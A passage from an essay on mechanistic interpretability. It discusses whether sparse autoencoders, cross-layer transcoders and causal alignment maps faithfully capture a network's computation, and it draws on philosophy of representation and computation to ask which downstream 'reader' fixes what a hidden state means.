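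The distance between hidden states doesn't prove that the pathway changed, though. If a dictionary leaves out a direction that no later block reads, the residual stream carries the omission to the end, so the later states differ from the originals even if every block does what it normally does. One could rule this out by comparing what each block adds to the stream instead of the whole stream.

Braun and colleagues also retrained each kind of dictionary from a different random start. The local autoencoders learned similar features again, as did the dictionaries trained to match later hidden states as well as the output. The dictionaries trained only on the output learned quite different features. Many sets of features are therefore compatible with the final output, and matching the later hidden states narrows the choice considerably.

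The extra term also has drawbacks. It forces the dictionary to reproduce later hidden states in full, which may bring back features that make little difference to the output, as Braun and colleagues acknowledge. Training on the output also took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training. However, when the researchers matched dictionaries by their effect on the loss, features from the third version scored higher than local ones on automated measures of interpretability at layers 2 and 6, with no significant difference at layer 10.

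This kind of check is harder to apply to interchange interventions. When a dictionary reconstructs a natural state, the unmodified network provides the correct hidden state at every later layer. After a swap, there is usually no correct hidden state to compare with, because the algorithm predicts only the answer or the values of a few variables.

### Later work on training against the output

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that most of the benefit doesn't require training on the output from the beginning. Karvonen trained autoencoders locally and used the output only for the last 25 million tokens, with the loss

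$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert h_\ell - \hat h_\ell \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \text{KL}(\hat y, y)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ keeps the two terms equal in size. In Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, this short final stage removed 20 to 50 percent of the extra prediction loss that the autoencoder caused. For most sparsity levels it did as well as full end-to-end training or better, though it did worse with only 20 active features.

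A very small, rank-2 adjustment to the autoencoder captured more than half of the improvement. Karvonen infers that local training already finds meaningful features and leaves an error that is easy to correct. That weakens the case that features should be judged only by their effect on the output. Scores on other tests of feature quality were mixed. For one type of autoencoder, single features matched known concepts better after the final stage, but removing features became less effective at correcting a classifier's bias.

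*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes the opposite approach by keeping the dictionary and making small changes to the language model's weights, so the reader is partly retrained. Good performance after this adjustment shows that slightly different layers could use the features, but not that the original layers do. Karvonen reports that adapting only the layers after the dictionary worked significantly worse than adjusting the dictionary.

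### How cross-layer transcoders skip steps

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders to produce simpler descriptions of how a model reaches an answer. When they replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with the largest of these transcoders, the new model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. The average path from an input token to the output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for transcoders trained on one layer each.

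Some of that simplification comes from merging repeated steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer transcoders gave a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, while the cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in layer 1. In the single-layer version, the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and they reinforced each other. The cross-layer version doesn't show this loop, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that it would be unfaithful if the original model contains the loop.

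*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows how this can happen with a network whose workings are known. The network takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. Its first layer computes

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

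If $a$ and $b$ differ, exactly one of $e$ and $f$ is 1, and if $c$ and $d$ differ, exactly one of $g$ and $h$ is 1. The second layer computes $\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 only if both pairs differ. The trained cross-layer transcoder gave the right output for both layers on all 16 possible inputs, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used no features in the second layer. Instead, eight features in the first layer acted as a look-up table and wrote the final answer directly. The real network can't do this, because it computes the answer only in the second layer, by combining the results of the first.

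The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. It depends on the length of a feature's output vectors joined end to end, which grows only with the square root of the number of layers when the feature writes equally strongly to each. A feature that writes to nine layers this way therefore incurs at most three times the penalty of one that writes to a single layer, while nine separate features would incur nine times the penalty.

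A blog post on the same project reports similar signs in real models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas single-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the cross-layer features' contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the true circuits of these models.

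Olah (2025) explains in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* why single-layer transcoders are less prone to this problem. They have to reproduce the model's state after every step, and two sorting algorithms that matched in memory after every step would probably have to be the same algorithm. This favors checking each block in turn, because a longer reader checked only at its end gives a replacement more room to reach the same output by a different computation.

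Ameisen and colleagues also found that their simplified model was more reliable over short distances. They made the same changes to the original model and the simplified one, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. This shows how far the simplified model can be trusted, but not how far a layer's influence extends in the original model.

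### Checking how a block responds

Matching one block's output still doesn't guarantee that a transcoder uses the same mechanism. Olah trained transcoders to imitate a network that computes the absolute value of each number in its input separately. When 5 percent of the data was a single repeated input, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere, the transcoder developed a feature, absent from the network, that detected this whole pattern and produced the output for it.

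The two mechanisms give the same output for the repeated input but respond differently when it changes slightly. In the real network, each output depends only on the corresponding input, whereas the memorising feature makes each of the three outputs depend on all three inputs. The two mechanisms therefore have different *Jacobians*, the matrices of rates at which each output changes with each input. Olah added a penalty on the squared difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the network's, $\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert^2$, which removed the memorising feature in this example. Olah presents the result as preliminary and doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models.

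*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) had already used the Jacobian to choose the features themselves. The method first finds the directions in which a layer's activations vary, drops those with little variance, and rescales the rest to have equal variance. It then computes the Jacobian from this layer to the next on every data point and uses it to find the directions that affect the next layer most. It drops directions with no effect and scales the others by the size of their effect.

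For example, suppose two coordinates $f_1$ and $f_2$ vary equally and the next layer computes only $3(f_1 + f_2)$. The Jacobian is (3, 3). The method keeps the direction halfway between the two coordinates, with a weight of $\sqrt{18}$, or about 4.2, and drops the direction along which one coordinate rises as much as the other falls. The first step alone, principal component analysis (PCA), can't distinguish these directions because it uses only how the activations vary.

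Despite its name, the local interaction basis depends partly on layers beyond the next block. Bushnaq and colleagues work backwards from the last layer, so when they reach a given layer, they have already removed directions in the next one that have no later effect. They also treat the residual stream as part of the next layer, so a direction can count because the stream carries it forward, even if the next block doesn't use it.

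They tried a version that used the Jacobian to the final layer throughout and got similar results, so they chose the local version, which required less computation. This is some evidence that the choice of reader made little difference in their experiments, though the backward procedure makes the two versions more alike than you would expect from their names.

The method worked best on small networks. In five transformers trained on modular addition (adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113), PCA produced about 14 irrelevant features in the middle layer, while the local interaction basis produced only 3. But the individual features were no easier to interpret.

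In a small image classifier, the method isolated one direction at each layer that separated animals from vehicles. In the final layer, this direction correctly ranked a random animal-vehicle pair of images 93.2 percent of the time, close to the whole model's 94.6 percent. When Bushnaq and colleagues set each image's value along the direction to the average for its true group, the model's accuracy at naming all ten kinds of object rose from 47.6 to 54.6 percent. The network therefore reads this direction in the expected way.

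The results for language models were disappointing. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but most of the others had no clear meaning. The researchers could remove 80 to 95 percent of the interactions between adjacent layers while keeping the rise in loss below 0.1, but PCA did almost as well. The method allows no more features than dimensions, so it would miss some if the model represents more than that. Its poor results are therefore weak evidence about whether the next layer is the right reader.

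Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, removed that limit. They trained one sparse autoencoder on an MLP's input and another on its output, and penalised the size of the Jacobian entries between the two sets of features, so that each output feature depends on only a few input features. In Pythia models, this made the connections much sparser with only slightly worse reconstruction. The connections also became far sparser in trained models than in models with random weights. Training therefore seems to organise how the next block uses its input. A local autoencoder's training objective ignores the block, so it doesn't favour features that reveal this organisation.

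### Can the next layer determine the axes?

Yamins and Nayebi give a theoretical reason to think that a single non-linear step tells us a lot about the layer before it. They call their subject *contravariance* because the variety of possible solutions shrinks as the task gets harder. They compare two networks, $A$ and $B$, that solve the same task. Let $z^A$ and $z^B$ be the values that enter the non-linear functions of a given layer. The networks are *weakly aligned* at that layer if an affine map that loses no information turns one into the other for every input:

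$$z^B = T z^A + c.$$

Two networks are *strongly aligned* at a layer if their individual units correspond, apart from order and scale. Weak alignment at a single layer doesn't imply strong alignment, because $T$ could be a rotation that mixes all the units. But Yamins and Nayebi prove that if two adjacent layers are weakly aligned, every unit in the earlier layer has a matching unit in the other network, provided the unit meets certain conditions.

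Suppose network $A$ has two units, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and network $B$ has units equal to $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$. These layers are weakly aligned. After a ReLU, however, $A$'s response bends where $z_1 = 0$ or $z_2 = 0$, and $B$'s bends where $z_1 = -z_2$ or $z_1 = z_2$. An affine map can't move a bend to a different set of inputs, so the next layers can't be weakly aligned. They can be weakly aligned only if the units match before the ReLU.

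Yamins and Nayebi call a ReLU unit *used* if the data include inputs on both sides of its bend, the next layer gives it a non-zero weight, and at least part of its bend does not coincide with another unit's. If a layer has $d$ units and no network of this design can solve the task with fewer than $m$ used units, at least a fraction $m/d$ of the layer's units must match. For example, if the layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 60 used ones, at least 60 percent must match. They prove a similar result for softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.

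The next layer's non-linearity therefore supplies a constraint that a linear comparison of hidden states lacks. Whether the final output could supply the same constraint depends on how closely the networks agree there. Exact weak alignment at the last layer would be enough, because a second theorem shows that it forces strong alignment at all the earlier layers compared. The theorem assumes that the networks are minimal, which roughly means that no layer contains redundant units, and it allows exceptions for a vanishingly small set of weights.

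With approximate agreement, the guarantee weakens at every step back. Let $e$ be the error at the last layer $s$, and let $L_\ell$ limit how much the error can grow from layer $\ell+1$ back to layer $\ell$. If $e$ is small enough for the theorem to apply, the share of units at layer $r$ that match with an accuracy of at least $\theta$ is no less than

$$1 - \frac{e^2 \prod_{\ell=r}^{s-1} L_\ell^2}{(1-\theta)^2\, d_r},$$

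where $d_r$ is the number of units in that layer. Yamins and Nayebi don't estimate $L_\ell$ for real networks, but suppose it is 2 everywhere, with $e = 0.1$, $\theta = 0.9$ and 1,000 units. One layer back, at least 99.6 percent of the units match. Four layers back, the guarantee is 74 percent, and five layers back it has disappeared. A comparison at an intermediate layer would start the calculation again from a smaller distance, so it can add information even when the output is in principle sufficient.

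This may help explain why Braun and colleagues' end-to-end dictionaries differed so much between training runs. Their outputs agreed only approximately, and a dictionary with 60 times as many features as dimensions is unlikely to be minimal. Adding targets at the later layers made the features consistent. The theorem doesn't cover these dictionaries, so this is only an analogy.

The theorem also requires the networks to agree, up to an affine map, on the whole vector of last-layer values for every input. Two models that only produce the same top-scoring token could differ much more.

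Yamins and Nayebi don't know how close real networks are to being minimal. They expect hard tasks to make networks use a substantial share of their units, and they see no reason why training should favour the exceptional weights, but they leave both questions to future measurements.

In transformers, the result on individual axes applies to the hidden units of MLP blocks and, in a modified form, to attention heads. It doesn't apply to the residual stream, where the theory supports only weak alignment, so the stream's own coordinates have no special status. The non-linear functions in the next MLP single out the directions in the stream that its units respond to. But Ameisen and colleagues note that neurons often respond to a mixture of several concepts, so we can't tell from these directions which variables the state encodes.

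The theorem also depends on the maps between the networks being affine. If an analyst may use any invertible map, they can no longer learn anything from the bends, because the map can bend the space itself. The requirement that units be used still helps decide what to count as read. It excludes the idle gender neuron, whose outgoing weights are all zero, and an analyst can check the requirement using only the data and the next layer's weights.

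## Can philosophy or tests of generalisation decide who the reader is?

Philosophers faced the problem of choosing a reader long before researchers studied the insides of language models. Theories of mental content have to specify whose use of an inner state gives it its meaning, and theories of computation have to explain why a rock doesn't run every program. Another approach is to leave the reader unspecified and compare accounts of a hidden state by how well they predict what the network does on new inputs.

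### The consumer of a signal

Teleological theories explain what a mental state represents by appealing to functions, roughly what the parts of a system are for (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*). Ruth Millikan's version separates the producer of a signal from its consumer, the system that responds to it. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with monkeys that have three alarm calls. They run into the trees when they hear the first, look up when they hear the second, and look down when they hear the third. The listeners' behaviour fixes what each call means. The first call means "leopard" because running into a tree helps a monkey survive when a leopard is near.

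The listener's ear processes the call first, but it only turns sound into nerve impulses, as it would for any other sound. The monkey's response is suited to leopards only when it runs. The example therefore favours the ultimate consumer, which in a neural network would be the whole remaining network. Training also supports this view, because it adjusts every block according to its effect on the final prediction, so if blocks have functions at all, they get them from the output.

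But a part of an animal can also be a consumer. Baker and colleagues distinguish an internal state's effect on outward behaviour from its effect on another subsystem. For example, neurons in the prefrontal cortex may hold something in working memory that a person never acts on, and we can still say that the memory system uses it. By the same reasoning, the next block could count as a consumer with a small function of its own.

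Millikan's distinction applies to both the next block and the whole remaining network, so it can't be used to choose between them. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) identifies a similar limit in teleological theories, which explain what a state means within a system that already has an organised user and so can't also explain how the first such user came about. In a network, these theories can explain what a hidden state means to a given reader, but not at which block that reader ends.

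Knowing what consumes a representation may not tell us what it represents either. Neuroscientists have known for decades that the frog's optic tectum, a visual area, responds to moving dark spots and drives the frog to catch prey. Baker and colleagues point out that researchers still disagree about what this activity represents and in what format. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) concludes from the work of the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who also stresses downstream consumers, that finding out what language models represent requires studying their mechanisms.

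### Defining representation by readout

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, offer a machine-learning relative of these theories. They define representation with a readout procedure $\pi$, which extracts a signal $s$ from a hidden state $h$:

$$h \text{ represents } s \iff \pi(h) = s.$$

One advantage is that a state can be wrong. Suppose somebody sees a rope and reports a snake. If the readout is the person's report, the brain state represents a snake. The true label is "rope", so the state misrepresents the rope.

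The definition leaves $\pi$ open. In the rope example, the readout includes everything up to behaviour. For dreams, Onoo and colleagues also allow a decoder that researchers have trained on a person's waking brain activity. In their experiments on neural networks they use *feature inversion*, which searches for the input whose hidden state comes closest to the given one:

$$\pi(h) = \arg\min_x L(f(x), h).$$

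Here $f$ is the part of the network before the hidden state, and $L$ measures the mismatch. This readout runs the earlier layers repeatedly and never uses the later ones. It therefore isn't a consumer in Millikan's sense, although the paper cites her theory as a source of its approach.

With this readout, a single image occupied a large region of the space of hidden states. Onoo and colleagues could still recover an image accurately from the lower and middle layers of VGG19, an image classifier, after adding so much noise that the hidden state had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the original. This shows how redundantly those layers store an image. The layers that follow might respond to the noisy state quite differently. The definition would allow either the next block or the whole remaining network in place of $\pi$.

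### Does a rock run every program?

In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B, and a rock passes through the physical states $r_1, r_2, r_3, r_4$ in turn. If we define A as "$r_1$ or $r_3$" and B as "$r_2$ or $r_4$", the rock goes through A, B, A, B. These definitions are gerrymandered in the same way as the coloured line in the first section. John Searle made a similar argument to Putnam's in 1992.

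Chalmers (1994), in *On implementing a computation*, replied that a system implements a computation only if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. The mapping therefore has to hold for what would have happened as well as what did. Nothing about the rock ensures that it would have moved to B if it had been in A at some other time. Chalmers also required computational states to have several components, each with its own counterpart in the physical system. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, concluded that implementing a particular automaton of this kind places a very strong constraint on a physical system.

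*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that some defenders of triviality extend the mapping to all the "what if" cases by defining states as arbitrary disjunctions. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) defends the weaker claim that over a finite period every open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton does when it runs. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) objects that an arbitrary mapping provides no lawful counterpart to intervening on the computation's variables.

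Sutter and colleagues' theorem about neural networks is harder to dismiss in this way, because an alignment map gives the right answer after every intervention, while Putnam's labels cover only what the rock actually did. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument. One could still require, as Chalmers does, that each variable have its own physical part. But if the parts must be individual units or groups of units, this requirement would also exclude the trained equality network, whose variables researchers could separate only after rotating the hidden layer.

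### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the triviality result but deny that it is a serious problem. They say a network implements an algorithm if one can apply an invertible translation to the network's variables and then group the results into the algorithm's variables. If they allow every such translation, the theorem's conclusion follows.

They defend this as a minimal notion of implementation because it meets the requirements of an interventionist theory of explanation, in which explaining something means knowing what one could change to make it different. For every question of the form "what if this variable had another value?", the translation supplies an operation on the network that gives the algorithm's answer. The operations are also modular, so an analyst can change one variable and leave the others alone. One could even read the theorem's proof as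 a method for controlling networks.

The recipe may be hard to follow in practice. Geiger and colleagues emphasise that Sutter and colleagues found it difficult to learn the necessary maps. That was true of the algorithm that copies a whole input vector, but reversible networks matched several other algorithms almost perfectly, so difficulty alone does little to prevent such matches.

A claim that a network implements an algorithm may be true and still explain very little. Geiger and colleagues think such a claim would be enough if the aim were to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs for one network at one moment. But researchers observe only a sample of a network's behaviour and want to know about the rest. They may also want to predict what the network will do after further training, and most tasks have no exact boundary. Geiger and colleagues argue that, for these purposes, the algorithm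 has to run on *vehicles* (the states or patterns that carry content) that are native to how the system works.

Their example is a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, matching or not matching. If the child has learned a general algorithm, it should also work when arrows replace the faces, because the child only has to recognise whether the arrows point the same way and the remaining steps stay the same. If the algorithm fits only through a mapping foreign to the child's way of thinking, we have little reason to expect the child to succeed with arrows.

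An algorithm that fits a network perfectly can fail to explain the network's errors. Suppose a network solves the equality task except that it treats one pair of different faces as identical. An algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, but by that algorithm's standard the network never makes a mistake. We can say that the network misrepresents the two faces only if we prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly worse.

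### A circuit with a missing variable

Geiger and colleagues use two small circuits to show how strange a valid translation can be. Both solve the equality task on four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each 0 or 1. The *two-step circuit* computes $P$ (whether $a = b$) and $Q$ (whether $c = d$), then outputs 1 if $P = Q$. The *shortcut circuit* also has two internal variables. $D_1$ equals $P$, and $D_2$ is already the answer, computed directly from all four inputs. The circuit outputs $D_2$, and nothing reads $D_1$.

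| Pairs that match | $D_1$ | $D_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The shortcut circuit doesn't store $Q$, but we can recover it, because $Q$ is true exactly when $D_1 = D_2$. The translation from $(D_1, D_2)$ to $(P, Q)$ is invertible, so the shortcut circuit implements the two-step algorithm.

Suppose only the first pair matches and we want to set $P$ to false. This would make $P$ and $Q$ both false, so the output should change from 0 to 1. Setting $D_1$ to 0 doesn't change the output by itself. We also have to replace the function that computes $D_2$ with one that ignores $a$ and $b$ and gives 1 when $c$ and $d$ differ. To set $P$ to true, we fix $D_1$ at 1 and make $D_2$ equal 1 when $c$ and $d$ match. Geiger and colleagues conclude that what carries the content "the first pair matches" in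 this circuit has to be an operation that rewrites part of the circuit, and can't simply be a set of internal states.

For any single input, this has the same effect as a swap with a non-linear alignment map. In the example, the swap moves the internal state from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which the circuit also produces by itself whenever neither pair matches. The edited state is therefore natural even for the intended class. Reducing the reader's depth doesn't help either, because only one copying step remains. The mapping passes both checks, even though the shortcut circuit seems never to compare $P$ with $Q$.

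### What makes a vehicle native?

Geiger and colleagues don't define "native" precisely. The most direct definition would be that a vehicle is native if the network's own later components respond to it. By that definition $D_2$ is native and $D_1$ isn't, which explains why the translation seems wrong. Every frozen reader gives the same answer for this circuit. In the onion code, however, a single step reads only the first stored token, so whether the code for the fifth token is native depends on the reader.

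Requiring the translation to be linear doesn't mention a reader. It would exclude recovering $Q$, which requires a non-linear check of whether $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal. Geiger and colleagues think the search for native vehicles can partly justify a focus on linear maps, though they expect some networks to need more complicated ones. But the usual argument for linear codes depends on what the next component can easily extract, so it still assumes something about the reader.

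*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) avoids learned maps. It simplifies a network by keeping some activations and replacing others, and treats the ones it keeps as the variables. This definition of a vehicle needs no reader, but it is too strict for networks that spread a variable over many units.

One could also call a vehicle native if training produced it because it was useful. Training rewards the final prediction, so "useful" here means useful to all the computation that follows, including computation at later words. The reader is then the whole remaining network again. This definition would also exclude the Othello features that arise only because the same weights run at every position.

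Simplicity is a more promising candidate, because we can describe the onion code in one line without deciding how many steps may read it. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that people and neural networks tend to learn solutions with short descriptions. But a description's length depends on the language it is written in, and several equally short descriptions may fit the same network.

### What new inputs can rule out

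Analysts might not need to define "native" in advance if they can test predictions instead. An analyst could propose an alignment map and an algorithm, test them on inputs not used to find the map, and keep them only if they still work.

This excludes maps that amount to look-up tables. The map in the AND example has an entry for each pair of known inputs but none for a new pair, much as the flexible maps for untrained language models failed on unseen names. New inputs can also rule out an algorithm that matches the network only because of a coincidence in the test data. Suppose a network outputs its first input and ignores its second, but the two are equal in every test case. An algorithm that outputs the second input would pass every test, and only a case in which the inputs differ would show that it is wrong.

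The choice of new inputs therefore matters as much as their number. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines a mechanistic explanation as one that applies to a particular behaviour and a particular distribution of examples. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes how replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

But no new input can rule out the translation of the shortcut circuit, because the rule that recovers $Q$ is correct for all 16 inputs and the two circuits always give the same output. Using arrows as inputs wouldn't distinguish the circuits either, if both received "up" and "down" as 0 and 1.

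Further training might distinguish the two circuits. Suppose we keep the internal variables fixed and retrain only the last step to report whether the second pair matches. In the two-step circuit, the last step can copy $Q$, but in the shortcut circuit it has to learn whether $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal, which no single weighted sum with a threshold can do. If the last step is that simple, only the two-step circuit can learn the new task. A prediction about retraining therefore depends on what the next component could extract, while a prediction about the present network's answers depends on everything up to the output. Testing predictions doesn't remove the need to choose a reader, because deciding what to predict already implies one.

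### Predicting when a language model will be right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence that causally located variables help predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They studied five tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used distributed alignment search to locate a task's variables on ordinary prompts, then tried to predict whether the model would answer altered prompts correctly.

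Their most successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, takes the value of a variable from the new prompt and inserts it into several prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If the answers then change as the algorithm predicts, the model probably computed the variable correctly on the new prompt. If they don't, its answer to that prompt is probably wrong.

On the name task, switching to names from another language lowered the model's accuracy from 98 to 83 percent. Counterfactual simulation ranked a prompt that the model got right above one that it got wrong 99.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.7 percent for the best measure based on the model's own confidence. On another task, which asked whether a price lay between two others, changing the currency format gave ranking figures of 85.6 percent for counterfactual simulation and 63.1 percent for the best confidence measure.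 Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten altered settings.

These results support the view that variables found by intervention can help predict unseen behaviour. They don't favour a particular depth for the reader, because every intervention ran through the whole remaining network and no experiment compared it with a shorter reader. The study used only linear alignment maps, so it also doesn't test whether a contrived map would have predicted less well.

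One of its findings counts against relying on interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) alone. Variables with higher IIA were generally better predictors, but this did not hold as IIA approached 100 percent. Some locations in early layers had high IIA and still predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to give the right answer. If so, the mistakes happen later, and an analyst has to examine the later layers to find them. When two locations have similar IIA, Huang and colleagues propose choosing the one that better predicts correctness.

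### Many explanations for one network

Even a small network can have thousands of explanations that pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive-or, then listed every possible explanation of it. They found 85 sub-networks that performed the task perfectly alone. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates.

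They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for groups of units that could carry its variables. Exclusive-or has 56 suitable formulas, apart from trivial variations. They tested only two of these and found 159 mappings with perfect IIA, and both formulas fitted. Because they used no learned alignment maps and the network was very shallow, neither flexible maps nor a deep reader can be the whole cause of the problem.

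Testing on held-out inputs can't decide between the explanations either. Apart from the small amount of noise in the experiment, exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, and the explanations already agree on all of them. Preferring the sparsest circuits didn't single out one explanation.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. The number fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on more logic gates at once, up to four. This agrees with Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's contravariance principle, that harder tasks have fewer possible solutions. It is also a reason to test explanations on networks with broad abilities.

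Whether the remaining choice matters depends on what an explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that a pragmatist could accept several incompatible explanations as long as each predicts behaviour or helps to control it. Somebody who wants to know which algorithm the network really runs can accept at most one of them.

Studies of larger models disagree about how different alternative circuits are. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally distinct circuits that perform the same function in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) the alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain groups of neurons in pretrained language models and found that alternatives were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less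 common when it was confident. Some of the variety may come from the methods used to find circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) showed in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that small changes to the data or settings can lead to very different circuits.

Perfect behaviour doesn't determine a network's mechanism, even when researchers can test every group of units. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that track, with 100 percent accuracy, whether a sequence has contained an odd number of ones so far. It searched each network for the smallest group of units that would transfer this variable from one input to another in more than 90 percent of swaps. That group had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. Researchers can treat all 30 as the same when predicting their answers, but to change what a network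 stores, they have to know which units to edit in that network.
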